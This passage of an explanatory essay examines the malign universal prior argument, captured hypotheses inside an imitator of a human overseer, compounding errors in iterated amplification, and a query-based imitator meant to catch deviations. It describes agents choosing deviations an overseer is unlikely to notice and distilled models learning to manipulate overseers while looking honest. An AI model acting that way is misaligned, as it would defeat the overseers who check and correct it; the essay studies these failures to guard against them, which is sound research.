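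They reply that, to choose an action, this part needs a model of what each possible action would cause. A simple model covers only effects within the computation. For example, attending to the overseer's previous answer might make the prediction more accurate. A more complex model adds that the computation runs on a machine on Earth and that the part's choices could affect the outside world. Both models fit everything the part has experienced, because engineers build computers so that a running program affects nothing outside until it produces its output. But the complex model needs extra rules for how the part's choices, including those it never makes, would affect the outside world. The part would therefore have little reason to take that model seriously. It could know a great deal about Earth, which helps it predict a person who lives there, without any idea that its own choices can affect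 Earth.

This is a good answer for a part that exists only because it predicts well. It doesn't apply to Christiano's agents, who acquired their goals over a long history in a simulated universe and have worked out how someone might use their output.

Cohen and Hutter add an argument about how neural networks are trained. Suppose one part of a network computes what the human would do, and another part, which has hidden goals, controls whether that answer is passed on. During training, the second part always has to pass the answer on, so a network that did this automatically would predict equally well. Because training adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions, it should gradually remove the second part or repurpose it. Cohen and Hutter are less confident of this argument because it depends on the network's design. It doesn't apply to an ideal inductor, which changes the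 weights of its hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves.

### Three explanations of the same answers

Cohen and Hutter accept that a captured hypothesis is coherent, but doubt that a predictor would assign it much probability. Christiano's agents choose what to transmit by drawing at random from important places where a false prediction would give them influence. A program could make the same draw without simulating any agents, and Cohen and Hutter argue that this program would be much simpler. They compare three explanations of a record of human behaviour, such as the overseer's transcript.

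| Explanation | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Physics and location | How our world works, and where in it the transcript is |
| Direct draw | What makes a world important and exploitable, which of these worlds is ours, and where in it the transcript is |
| Agents' draw | A universe whose inhabitants make that same draw and transmit the result, which world they drew, and where in it the transcript is |

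The direct draw and the agents' draw both have to specify our world and this transcript, so those bits cancel. Cohen and Hutter think the remaining comparison favors the direct draw, because defining an important and exploitable world takes far fewer bits than specifying a universe whose inhabitants seek out such worlds and transmit data from them. Intelligent beings would not inevitably behave this way. They would have to carry out a resource-intensive and rather impractical plan for a very abstract benefit, without being able to check whether it worked.

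Suppose again that the true hypothesis takes 1,200 bits and the captured one takes 1,190, of which 390 describe the agents' universe and output channel and 800 select the overseer's transcript. The direct draw needs the same 800 bits to select the transcript. If 360 bits are enough to define an important and exploitable world, the direct draw takes 1,160 bits in total and outweighs the captured hypothesis by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. If the definition takes 420 bits, the total is 1,220 bits and the captured hypothesis outweighs the direct draw by the same factor.

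Cohen and Hutter also argue that Christiano made a mistake about location. He had observed that a program needs many bits to specify where in the universe its data come from, which leaves room for a shorter explanation. They reply that agents who draw a world at random must also draw the right location within it, which is unlikely for the same reason that the location takes many bits to specify. This is only partly right as a defence of the physics-and-location explanation, because agents who ignore unimportant places have fewer locations to choose from. But a program without agents can ignore those places too by drawing directly from the important ones, so it needs fewer bits for the same reason.

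If the direct draw has the most weight, the imitator should be much safer, because the program contains no one waiting for an important question. Once the past answers have singled out the overseer's transcript, the program predicts whatever appears there next, as the true hypothesis does, even if an AI has taken over the overseer's computer and is writing the text.

The direct draw could also let the agents manipulate the prediction again if its definition of importance is careless. Agents elsewhere may be simulating the overseer, and a program that counts their simulation as an important world might draw it, along with any changes they plan to make. The direct draw is harmless only if it puts nearly all of its weight on worlds that no one is manipulating.

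### Christiano's replies

Christiano had foreseen that a program might search for important predictions directly, and he debated the comparison with Cohen at length in 2021. Much of the debate concerned the output channel, and Cohen argued that the agents cannot find out how it works. In the formal model, a simple computer called a Turing machine computes their universe on its work tapes and writes the output on a separate tape that nobody inside the universe can observe. Cohen's example was a machine with ten internal states and 80 instructions that govern the output. Each instruction can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, so there are 3^80, or about 10^38, possible output rules, and the agents have almost no evidence about which one applies.

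Christiano replied that the agents only have to do better than a rule that reads the real data, which is very hard to specify. If the laws of physics were those of the Game of Life, a rule that reads a hard disk would have to follow a moving pattern of cells and turn its magnetization into bits, which would take many extra instructions. The agents could instead write the same data into the successive states of a single cell. They could also repeat the data in many other places, so that many different rules would pick it up.

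They don't need to know which rule is in use either. A rule that swaps 0s and 1s garbles the whole transcript, so the inductor eliminates that hypothesis early. An altered answer can reach the inductor only through a rule that has already transmitted all the past answers correctly.

This reply is strong against the physics-and-location explanation but weaker against the direct draw, which can pick out data by importance instead of physical address. Christiano thought the agents had an advantage there too, because they act on what matters to them without the program having to define importance. Cohen expected the definition to be short, since Christiano had stated the idea briefly. But a short English phrase can require a long program, and readers need a lot of background knowledge to understand "important decision".

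Christiano's remaining reply is about the choice of prior. The agents ignore predictors whose version of the universal prior does not make the agents' universe simple. A direct draw that did the same would have to describe the prior in the prior's own programming language, which requires an interpreter for that language. Christiano argued that even a simple interpreter is far longer than the shortest program for a rich universe. Cohen thought the agents would face a similar length penalty, because any universe where advanced agents evolve must also support large computations, but he acknowledged that people could reasonably have different intuitions.

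Doubts about the agents' motives are decisive only when the captured hypothesis and the true hypothesis are programs of similar length. If only one civilization in a hundred attempts the plan, the captured hypothesis needs fewer than seven extra bits. If it would otherwise have 1,000 times the weight of the true hypothesis, halving its weight only lowers its share from 99.9% to 99.8%.

### Predictors that no computer can run

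Because no program can calculate the universal prior, the agents can target only predictors that approximate it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes a timing problem with this. A close approximation has to run many programs, including the one that contains the agents. To watch the predictor, the agents must therefore simulate a world that contains a simulation of their own universe, and each layer runs more slowly than the one around it. They see the predictor read their output long after they produced it, when they can no longer change it.

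The agents might avoid this delay by reasoning about the predictor without fully simulating it. One commenter compared them to a chess program that chooses good moves even though it assumes both players will move at random later in the game.

The commenter also suggested studying the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. When giving any definite answer would make that answer false, the oracle answers at random. This avoids contradictions, but it may leave the agents with little control. If they ask the oracle what message they will send and then send the opposite, the only consistent forecast is random. If they send whatever it forecasts, many forecasts are consistent and they can't choose among them. The commenter replied that the result can still carry information. For example, if only two of 2^100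 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has conveyed 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could show which of these cases applies to the agents.

An inductor can also be computable from the start, so it needs no approximation, but the problem of timing remains. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), one reader proposed an inductor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any L-bit program it considers by at most L bits. Another reader replied that a program with its own goals can stay well within this limit by waiting and deviating only when that helps it.

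The limit on running time gives better protection, since a program that simulates a universe will usually exceed it. But it also excludes programs that predict the overseer by simulating our universe. The inductor then has to rely on faster programs, and the limit doesn't guarantee that these have no goals.

### Why one sceptic partly changed his mind

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, wrote that post to explain why he had moved partway towards Christiano's view. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how AIXI, an idealized agent based on the universal prior, can fail as a model of an agent that is part of the world it acts in. Wyeth changed his mind about capture because of a related failure.

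He had previously thought that the universal prior weighs hypotheses correctly. If it gave serious weight to the idea that its data came from a simulation, people should do the same, and there would be no attack. Cohen and Hutter use a similar argument against Christiano. If agents were the simplest explanation of human data, they would also be the simplest explanation of everything a person has observed. We would then have to believe in something like the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about the whole world.

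Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, above all with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, but the universal prior does not include this knowledge. Under this prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. The agents' focus on decisions gives them most of this information without the extra bits.

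This weakens Cohen and Hutter's comparison with Descartes, because a person who already expects to be a thinking being on an inhabited planet does not need a demon to explain it. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that any predictor that is very uncertain about how its "cameras" work may give weight to the possibility that they are simulated, which makes it vulnerable to capture.

Wyeth still lists many conditions the agents' universe would have to meet. It must be simple and have enough computing power to run the simulations, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. They probably also have to evolve fairly early, because a very late moment may take too many bits to specify. Intelligence must also arise by itself in the simulation, because if the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it would be simpler to use that description to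 point to the real predictor. This reasoning is close to Cohen and Hutter's case for the direct draw.

Wyeth also expects the inductor to learn over time. The agents are most likely to intervene at moments with short descriptions, and there are only 2,047 descriptions of ten bits or fewer, so at most about 0.2% of a million questions can have one. If the agents keep passing up these opportunities, the hypothesis that they will intervene at one of them loses weight. But this learning could be very slow, and the inductor might remain vulnerable around important moments for many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all.

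### Estimates of the difference in bits

The 2021 debate settled how to make the comparison. Christiano agreed that if a direct search for important predictions has more weight than the agents, the agents could take over only a tiny fraction of those predictions, which would not matter. If the agents have more weight, they control all of the important predictions. Cohen then estimated how many bits each side needs. He gave each estimate as a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the best guess he would reach after an hour's thought.

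| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge in a universe | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The universe has not yet begun to produce output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to transmit data from important worlds | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents' draw** | **96 bits** | |
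| **Direct draw** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

The best guesses favour the direct draw by 66 bits, or odds of about 7 × 10^19 to one. But the low ends of the agents' ranges add up to only 47 bits, while the range for the direct draw goes up to 100 bits. Cohen's uncertainty was therefore large enough to reverse the result, although he expected errors in the different figures to be correlated.

Christiano questioned several of the numbers. The two decisions account for 20 bits in total, which means only about one civilization in a million would try to manipulate a predictor. He found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen reasoned in part that most agents who tried to control their output would do so to keep their own simulation running, and a deviation could end it.

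Christiano also thought that the bit counts in the first three rows of the table were too high. A program could search many universes for any signal that agents had built to be easy to find, and he thought such a signal was extremely likely to be simpler to specify than an important prediction. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. His preliminary view was that the two searches differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

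A gap that small could depend on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that the choice of language changes Solomonoff's error bounds only by a constant, but the dispute here is about the constant itself. More data would not settle it, because both kinds of draw can match every past answer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, cites the standard reply that priors based on different computers converge as data accumulate, which doesn't help in this case. A lead of 8 bits gives odds of 256 to one and 15 bits gives about 33,000 to one, but nobody has calculated which side leads in any particular language.

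## The case that amplification multiplies any failure

An imitator that deviated from the overseer once in a million answers would be remarkably faithful, and someone who used it for a single question would have little to fear. But the finite tree of HCH combines 1,111,111 imitated answers into one. Suppose each answer has the same chance p of a harmful deviation, the deviations are independent, and any one of them spoils the result. The chance that the tree fails is then

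1 − (1 − p)^1,111,111.

| Chance of a harmful deviation per answer | Chance that the tree fails |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.11% |
| One in 100 million | 1.1% |
| One in 10 million | 10.5% |
| One in a million | 67% |
| One in 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Designers who would accept a 1% chance of failure need p to be about one in 110 million. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. Even if the test questions were typical of the questions in the tree, the designers would have to compare about 330 million imitated answers with the overseer's own, and find no harmful deviation, to be 95% confident that p is low enough.

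Christiano raised the same difficulty in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He considered a guarantee that the imitator makes a catastrophe at most 1 + ε times as likely as the overseer would, and suggested that in HCH, ε might have to be as small as about 1/N for a tree of N calls. The probability of a whole tree of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, so a factor of 1 + ε per call can grow to (1 + ε)^N. This stays below 2.72 if ε is 1/N, but can reach about 22,000 if ε is ten times larger.

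Christiano also expected the number of questions for the real overseer to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, so a tree of a million calls might need roughly a million human answers before anyone could rely on it. He thought it might be possible to avoid this by making each prediction take into account what the overseer would do elsewhere in the tree, so that one bound covers the whole tree. Cohen was a little sceptical that a looser ε would be enough, but said he did not understand the idea well enough to call it infeasible.

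### Growth over rounds of training

Iterated amplification never runs the whole tree, so it might seem to escape this arithmetic. Let d(k) be the greatest chance, over all questions, that the model A[k] gives a different answer from its ideal counterpart, a tree with k levels below the root and the real overseer in every position. Suppose the overseer makes b calls to A[k] for each amplified answer. The chance that at least one of these calls returns a wrong answer is at most b·d(k), whether or not the errors are independent. If all of them are right, the real overseer gives the ideal answer. Distillation then adds an error of at most e, so

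d(k+1) ≤ b·d(k) + e.

The starting model is itself a trained imitation, so d(0) = e. The limit is (b + 1)e after one round, (b² + b + 1)e after two, and (1 + b + … + b^k)e after k rounds. With ten calls per answer and six rounds, the limit is 1,111,111·e. The multiplier equals the number of human calls that A[6] stands for, so training in rounds saves computation but does not relax the accuracy required of each answer. If e is one in a million, the limit passes 1% in the fourth round, 11% in the fifth, and 100% in the sixth, at which point it no longer rules anything out.

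This is a worst case because it assumes that every wrong sub-answer leads the overseer to a wrong conclusion. A careful overseer would notice some of the errors. If only a share q of wrong sub-answers mislead the overseer, the factor b becomes b·q, which makes a large difference.

| Share of wrong sub-answers that mislead the overseer | Limit on the error after six rounds, with ten calls per answer |
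|---|---|
| 100% | 1,111,111 × e |
| 50% | 19,531 × e |
| 20% | 127 × e |
| 10% | 7 × e |
| 5% | 2 × e |

An overseer who catches more than nine in ten wrong sub-answers keeps the error bounded however many rounds follow.

Christiano hoped for models that correct their own faults in a similar way. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his argument that an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences will tend to pass the distortion on to its successors, and the distortion may grow. A "corrigible" agent, one that tries to help the overseer stay in control, would prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences even if it does not share them perfectly itself, so small errors would shrink.

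*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this picture, which it traces to ordinary engineering, where people build a bad version, watch it break and try again. That process is hard to apply to captured hypotheses, because engineers would see no failure until the agents inside them deviated, and the agents would choose deviations that the overseer is unlikely to notice. For those deviations, q could be close to 100%.

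### Longer episodes and unfamiliar questions

Researchers who train machines to copy human drivers and pilots encountered compounding errors long before anyone proposed HCH. The learner copies an expert over a series of steps, and each action affects the situation it faces next. If it steers slightly wrong, it may end up near the edge of the road, where the expert never drove and the training data offer no guidance. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

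*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the expected loss of a learner that errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path and never returns to it after its first error. In an episode of T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a million, the bound is one spoiled step per episode, and the expected loss itself is about half a step. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.001 steps.

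Interactive training can remove one factor of T from the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method in which the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these answers too. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by handing control from the learner to the expert one step later each time. Each delay adds to the total cost only when the learner's action differs from the expert's, and then by at most u. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If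 a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

Errors can compound less in a tree than in a long chain of actions. A wrong answer in the finite tree can affect only the humans between it and the root, and there are at most six of them, so the multiplier is N rather than N². But the imitated humans also write the sub-questions. A strange answer near the root can lead to sub-questions unlike any the overseer has seen, and the imitator's error rate on those may be much higher. Training that keeps collecting the overseer's reactions to the current model, as Christiano and colleagues did in their 2018 experiments, reduces this problem for the same reason that interactive training helps a driver.

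Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth can also be avoided without interaction. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one of the learner's candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and that the same policy governs every step. If the learner then maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions, its chance of leaving the expert's path depends on the number of recorded episodes and not on their length. A policy that departs from the expert's path in 1% of episodes will probably contradict one of the first few hundred recordings, however long each one is.

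This result is hard to apply to HCH, because each recorded episode would be a complete tree with the real overseer in every position. With 2^1,200 candidate policies, Foster and colleagues' bound requires about 83,000 recorded episodes to reduce the chance of departure to 1%, ignoring constants. At an hour per call, that is about 92 billion hours of the overseer's work. The guarantee would also cover only trees like those recorded, and agents inside a hypothesis could wait for a different kind of tree.

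All these bounds assume that the learner can start over after a failed episode. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare this to a driver who gets a new car after each crash. They study an imitator that can never start over, which is closer to the situation of designers who act on a dangerous answer.

### Why a majority vote does not stop coordinated deviations

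Engineers often make a reliable system from unreliable parts by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Christiano proposed a version of this for amplification in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. Three copies of a model discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and each then marks all the answers it approves of. The system chooses at random among the answers with the most approval. The copies need the discussion because an open question can have many good answers, so three copies that are working properly might each propose a different one.

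Against independent errors this works very well. If each copy fails with probability p, at least two of the three fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p of one in a million, that is about three in a trillion, and the finite tree's chance of failure drops from 67% to about 0.0003%, at three times the cost or a little more. Voting also stops the growth over rounds. If the overseer prepares three amplified answers, each from ten separate calls, and a vote decides between them, the recurrence becomes

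d(k+1) ≤ 3·(10·d(k))² + e.

With e at one in a million, d(k) never rises more than 0.1% above e, no matter how many rounds there are.

Christiano pointed out that this success requires sound copies to be able to recognize good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and no copy can tell them apart, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. It also requires that no bad copy be much more capable than the others, since such a copy may persuade them.

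The independence of the errors matters even more. If the computer always picks the imitator's most likely answer, all three copies start from the same answer, so there is nothing to compare. Suppose instead that it draws answers at random, and that a captured hypothesis holds 99.9% of the weight and its agents decide to deviate on this question. The probability that at least two of the three copies give the altered answer is then 99.9997%. Voting increases the influence of a hypothesis with more than half the weight and reduces the influence of one with less.

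For a captured hypothesis, a deviation rate of one in a million is therefore the share of questions on which the agents choose to deviate, and on those questions the deviation is almost certain. The agents might alter every answer in one tree out of a million and leave the rest alone, so far fewer trees would fail than the 67% that independent errors at the same average rate would spoil. But the agents would pick the tree whose answer mattered most to them, and the humans in that tree would have no honest sub-answers to compare with the altered ones.

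The overseer at the root would have trouble noticing. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares the overseer to a king who relies on all-seeing ministers to summarize the facts and predict what each policy would do. If the ministers coordinate their lies, they control the king's decisions. A bias that they all share can have the same effect without coordination. The ministers can also control the king without lying, since a careful selection of true statements can lead a person to almost any decision.

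Christiano treats arguments that reliably corrupt a person as a separate problem, because an argument that corrupts one copy of a person will also corrupt ten. His proposed solution, security amplification, breaks every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. This might protect an honest overseer from a manipulative question, but it gives little protection against a captured hypothesis, because its agents can deviate on even the simplest piece when nothing in the question prompts them to.

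### How a fault enters the next model's training answers

In iterated amplification, a model that deviates also helps produce the answers its successor learns from. Suppose the overseer is comparing two designs for a transit system, and A[2] understates the cost of tunnelling for one of them. The overseer asks A[2] for ten separate costs and adds them correctly, but the total is still too low. A[3] then learns to give that total directly, so it can repeat the error without consulting A[2].

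The inductor behind A[3] treats the recorded total as data. The hypothesis that gives the ideal tree's answers predicts a higher total, so it loses weight, while any hypothesis that includes the understated cost gains weight. More training answers with the same fault strengthen this effect. A captured hypothesis would normally lose weight for deviating, but here it isn't penalized because the training data contains the same deviation.

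The designers could not see this in the training results. They can measure the error e in the recurrence, which is how much A[3]'s answers differ from the amplified overseer's. But the quantity that matters is d, the distance from the ideal tree, which they can't measure because nobody can run that tree. In the worst case, d could grow tenfold in every later round even if e were zero each time.

Asking the overseer the same question again would not help either if the overseer still relies on A[2] for the cost of tunnelling. For a useful check, the overseer would have to work alone or with a model that lacks the fault. But after several rounds, an overseer without the latest model may be unable to answer the question.

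*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes how a similar fault could develop without a captured hypothesis at the start. An overseer might run many copies of a model with different random seeds and stop as soon as one proposes an appealing plan. Distillation would then favour whatever wins the overseer's approval fastest. After a few more rounds, the models could be very good at manipulating the overseer, whose only tools for finding and fixing the problem would be corrupted. Searching for corrupted models might make matters worse, because the search would favour models that look honest, and a corrupted model may be better at looking honest than an honest one.

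Flawed training answers are less damaging when the flaws are random. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose teacher has some probability of giving a corrupted answer at each step. If the learner only has recordings of the teacher, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. At a corruption rate of 1%, only about one in 23,000 recordings is free of corruption if each is 1,000 steps long. If the learner can ask the same noisy teacher about situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially.

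That is a good argument for interactive training, but the guarantee depends on the kind of corruption. When the learner does not know the corruption in advance, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the uncorrupted teacher always gives the same answer to the same question. They also require 1 − η(1 + ρ) to be positive, where ρ is the largest share of the corruption that can fall on any single wrong answer. This means the right answer must appear more often than any particular wrong one. If A[2] understates the cost of tunnelling every time, the right total never appears, so repeating the question does not reveal the error.

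### The dispute over inexact imitation

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would share that person's good qualities, but he asked Christiano how quickly this assurance weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. He thought the answer depended on the kind of error. An imitation that behaved just like Christiano, only slightly less intelligent, would be nearly as safe as Christiano, but one that merely passes for human would offer no protection against harms that people cannot detect. Yudkowsky also wanted assurance for the next layer, where a model imitates a whole team of imitations.

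Yudkowsky gave an example of how hard it might be to find a dishonest predictor. In a system that passes around a quadrillion messages, the predictor might need to alter only a billion of them, or one in a million, which it does by moving about a millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones. Each comparison with a real human's message then lowers its odds against an honest predictor by about one part in a million. At that rate, it takes about seven million human answers, each a day's work, to reduce the odds a thousandfold. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to allow for lucky guesses among a million competing predictors. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of human answers per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, but he did not give a method.

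Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not rely on it. He wanted models that might make many mistakes but did not pursue harmful goals, so that being less capable would not make them less safe. *Just Imitate Humans?* contains a similar reply, that small or moderate errors about human values do not seem world-ending. These replies are reasonable for errors that come from limited skill, but they do not cover agents that can match the overseer in every respect and choose to deviate in a single answer.

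The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which consults the real human when in doubt and has limits on how far it can depart from that human. In the discussion of the post, the researcher Adam Shimi objected that iterated amplification consists of many imitations in succession, so the model could drift further at every distillation even if each imitation drifts only slightly.

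Kosoy did not consider this fatal. The limits already apply to imitation over a long period, and more rounds only lengthen the period. The designers can compensate by lowering a parameter called α, which makes the imitator more cautious by having it take more hypotheses seriously. Kosoy said this has a downside, but a bounded one. Cohen agreed with Shimi that drift could accumulate. He thought the limits for successive rounds should chain together but would definitely grow.

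Kosoy and Cohen can both be right, because the recurrence gives a finite limit for any fixed number of rounds. The necessary caution may still be impractical. With ten calls per answer, going from six rounds to nine raises the multiplier from about 1.1 million to 1.1 billion. If the number of human answers must grow in proportion, as Christiano expected, those three extra rounds would require a thousand times as many.

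Kosoy's reply covers coordinated agents as well as the simple accumulation of errors. It limits how far the imitator departs from the person it imitates without assuming that those departures are independent, so the limit holds even if agents coordinate, provided the true hypothesis is among those the imitator takes seriously. The reply deals with contaminated training answers only by prevention, since faults will rarely enter them if every model from A[0] onwards is cautious enough. But once A[2] has a fault, the next model imitates an overseer with a faulty assistant, and it will reproduce the result even if it is perfectly cautious. Neither Kosoy nor Cohen proposed a way to remove such a fault later.

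Kosoy also acknowledged that after enough rounds the amplified overseer will be too complex for any new model to simulate exactly. None of the imitator's hypotheses is then completely true, so guarantees that assume a true one no longer apply. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) shows that if no available model matches the target, any training method that adds up errors step by step can end with an error larger than the best available model's by a factor at least proportional to the sequence length. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that this kind of mismatch contributes more to compounding errors than a shortage of data does.

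Some methods avoid the extra factor in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to avoiding it, even for a simple class of models. So in iterated amplification, e is unlikely to stay constant and may rise with every round as the target becomes more complex. Kosoy hoped to handle the mismatch with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world, but had only a rough idea of how to apply it here.

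## The case for asking the human when hypotheses disagree

A majority vote follows the hypothesis with the most weight, so it cannot stop a captured hypothesis that holds 99.9% of the weight. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator in which the true hypothesis needs only the remaining 0.1%. When the hypotheses with enough weight to be considered disagree about an answer, the imitator will probably make a query, asking the real overseer to answer instead. Kosoy and Cohen had this design in mind when they discussed whether limits on drift survive many rounds of training.

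### Choosing between answering and asking

The imitator goes through four steps for each new question:

1. It updates the weights of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, using only answers from the real overseer. Its own answers do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more hypotheses.
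3. It gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to one or less. Whatever is left over is the probability of a query, θ:

θ = 1 − (the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that answer).

Suppose the overseer decides which programs may run on a server. The imitator has three hypotheses: a captured one, the true one, and a crude sketch of the overseer's habits. The agents in the captured hypothesis have matched the overseer's decisions so far, but they want a certain harmful program to run.

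| Hypothesis | Weight | Ordinary program: run | Ordinary program: refuse | Harmful program: run | Harmful program: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Crude | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| **Lowest probability** | | **0.90** | **0.05** | **0.02** | **0.01** |

If α is 0.01, the imitator keeps all three hypotheses. For the ordinary program, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.95, so the imitator answers unaided 95% of the time. For the harmful program, they add up to 0.03, so the imitator queries the overseer with probability 0.97. An inductor that averaged the hypotheses by weight would have run the harmful program with probability 0.89.

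The harmful program can still run. The imitator runs it unaided with probability 0.02 and queries the overseer with probability 0.97. The overseer, if queried, runs it with probability 0.02, so the total is 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.039. More generally, as long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, the lowest probability that any of its hypotheses assigns to an answer cannot exceed the overseer's probability of giving that answer. The possibility of a query adds θ times the overseer's probability. No answer is therefore more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be from the overseer, and an answer that the overseer would never give cannot occur.

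If the overseer refuses the program, Bayes' rule cuts the captured hypothesis's weight from 0.90 to 0.085 and raises the true one's from 0.08 to 0.74. But this correction depends on α. With α at 0.1, the true hypothesis would need a weight of at least 0.098 to stay in the kept set, so the imitator would keep only the captured hypothesis. With no disagreement to trigger a query, it would never ask the overseer and would run the harmful program with probability 0.99.

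Asking the overseer to produce an answer is safer than asking them to approve the imitator's answer. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a human supervisor may not recognize a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the supervisor to stumble into.

Agents in a captured hypothesis keep a little influence when the overseer might really give any of several answers. Cohen suggested that using this influence would be their best remaining option. For example, if the overseer would choose either of two designs with probability 0.5, the agents can predict 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest probabilities that the hypotheses give the two designs are then 0.4 and 0.5, so the imitator queries the overseer the remaining 10% of the time, and the final probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. On average, each query provides slight evidence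 against the captured hypothesis. It would take about 340 queries, or 3,400 such questions, to reduce its odds relative to the true hypothesis a thousandfold.

### Keeping the true hypothesis in the set

All of this depends on the true hypothesis staying in the kept set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance that it is ever dropped is at most 0.1%.

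The proof tracks 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's weight, as answers arrive. Suppose the true hypothesis gives an answer probability p, and the weighted average of all hypotheses gives it probability m. If the overseer gives that answer, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p/m, and so multiplies 1/w by m/p. This happens with probability p, so the answer contributes p × m/p = m to the expected multiplier. The m's for all the answers add up to one, so 1/w does not rise on average. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most one chance in k of ever reaching k times its starting value. The chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls from w to α is therefore at most α/w, and any hypothesis with a weight above α is in the kept set.

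This argument assumes nothing about the other hypotheses, so it holds even if they are captured and coordinate. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter imagined captured hypotheses that match the overseer until they have pushed the true hypothesis out of the set, and then all deviate at once. Matching the overseer doesn't help them push it out, because their weight relative to the true hypothesis stays the same. Cohen replied that with a low enough α the true hypothesis is never pushed out, and that with too high an α the agents would not have to wait long to deviate.

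### How rare queries become

An imitator that always queried would be perfectly faithful and useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore also limit the queries. If θ(t) is the query probability at step t and there are m possible answers, the expected sum of θ(t)³ over all time is at most

S = m × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

Since this sum is finite, the query probability must tend to zero, although the total number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, a query probability of 1/√t satisfies a bound of this kind, because its cubes sum to about 2.6. It gives about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

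If the imitator saw every answer, the squared disagreements among the hypotheses it keeps would have a finite expected sum. But it sees the overseer's answer only when it queries, which adds a third factor of θ, so the bound is on the sum of cubes instead.

Queries can become rare without giving the agents a chance to manipulate predictions unchecked, because the imitator queries when the kept hypotheses disagree rather than on a schedule set in advance. If every kept hypothesis matches the overseer for a year, the imitator may make no queries that year, but the first serious deviation would still trigger one. Unlike a random check, a query also comes before anyone acts on the answer.

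The theorem about harmful events is weaker than it may sound. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the overseer answers every question, and q the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the kept set. The proof shows that

q × e^(−(t²S/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

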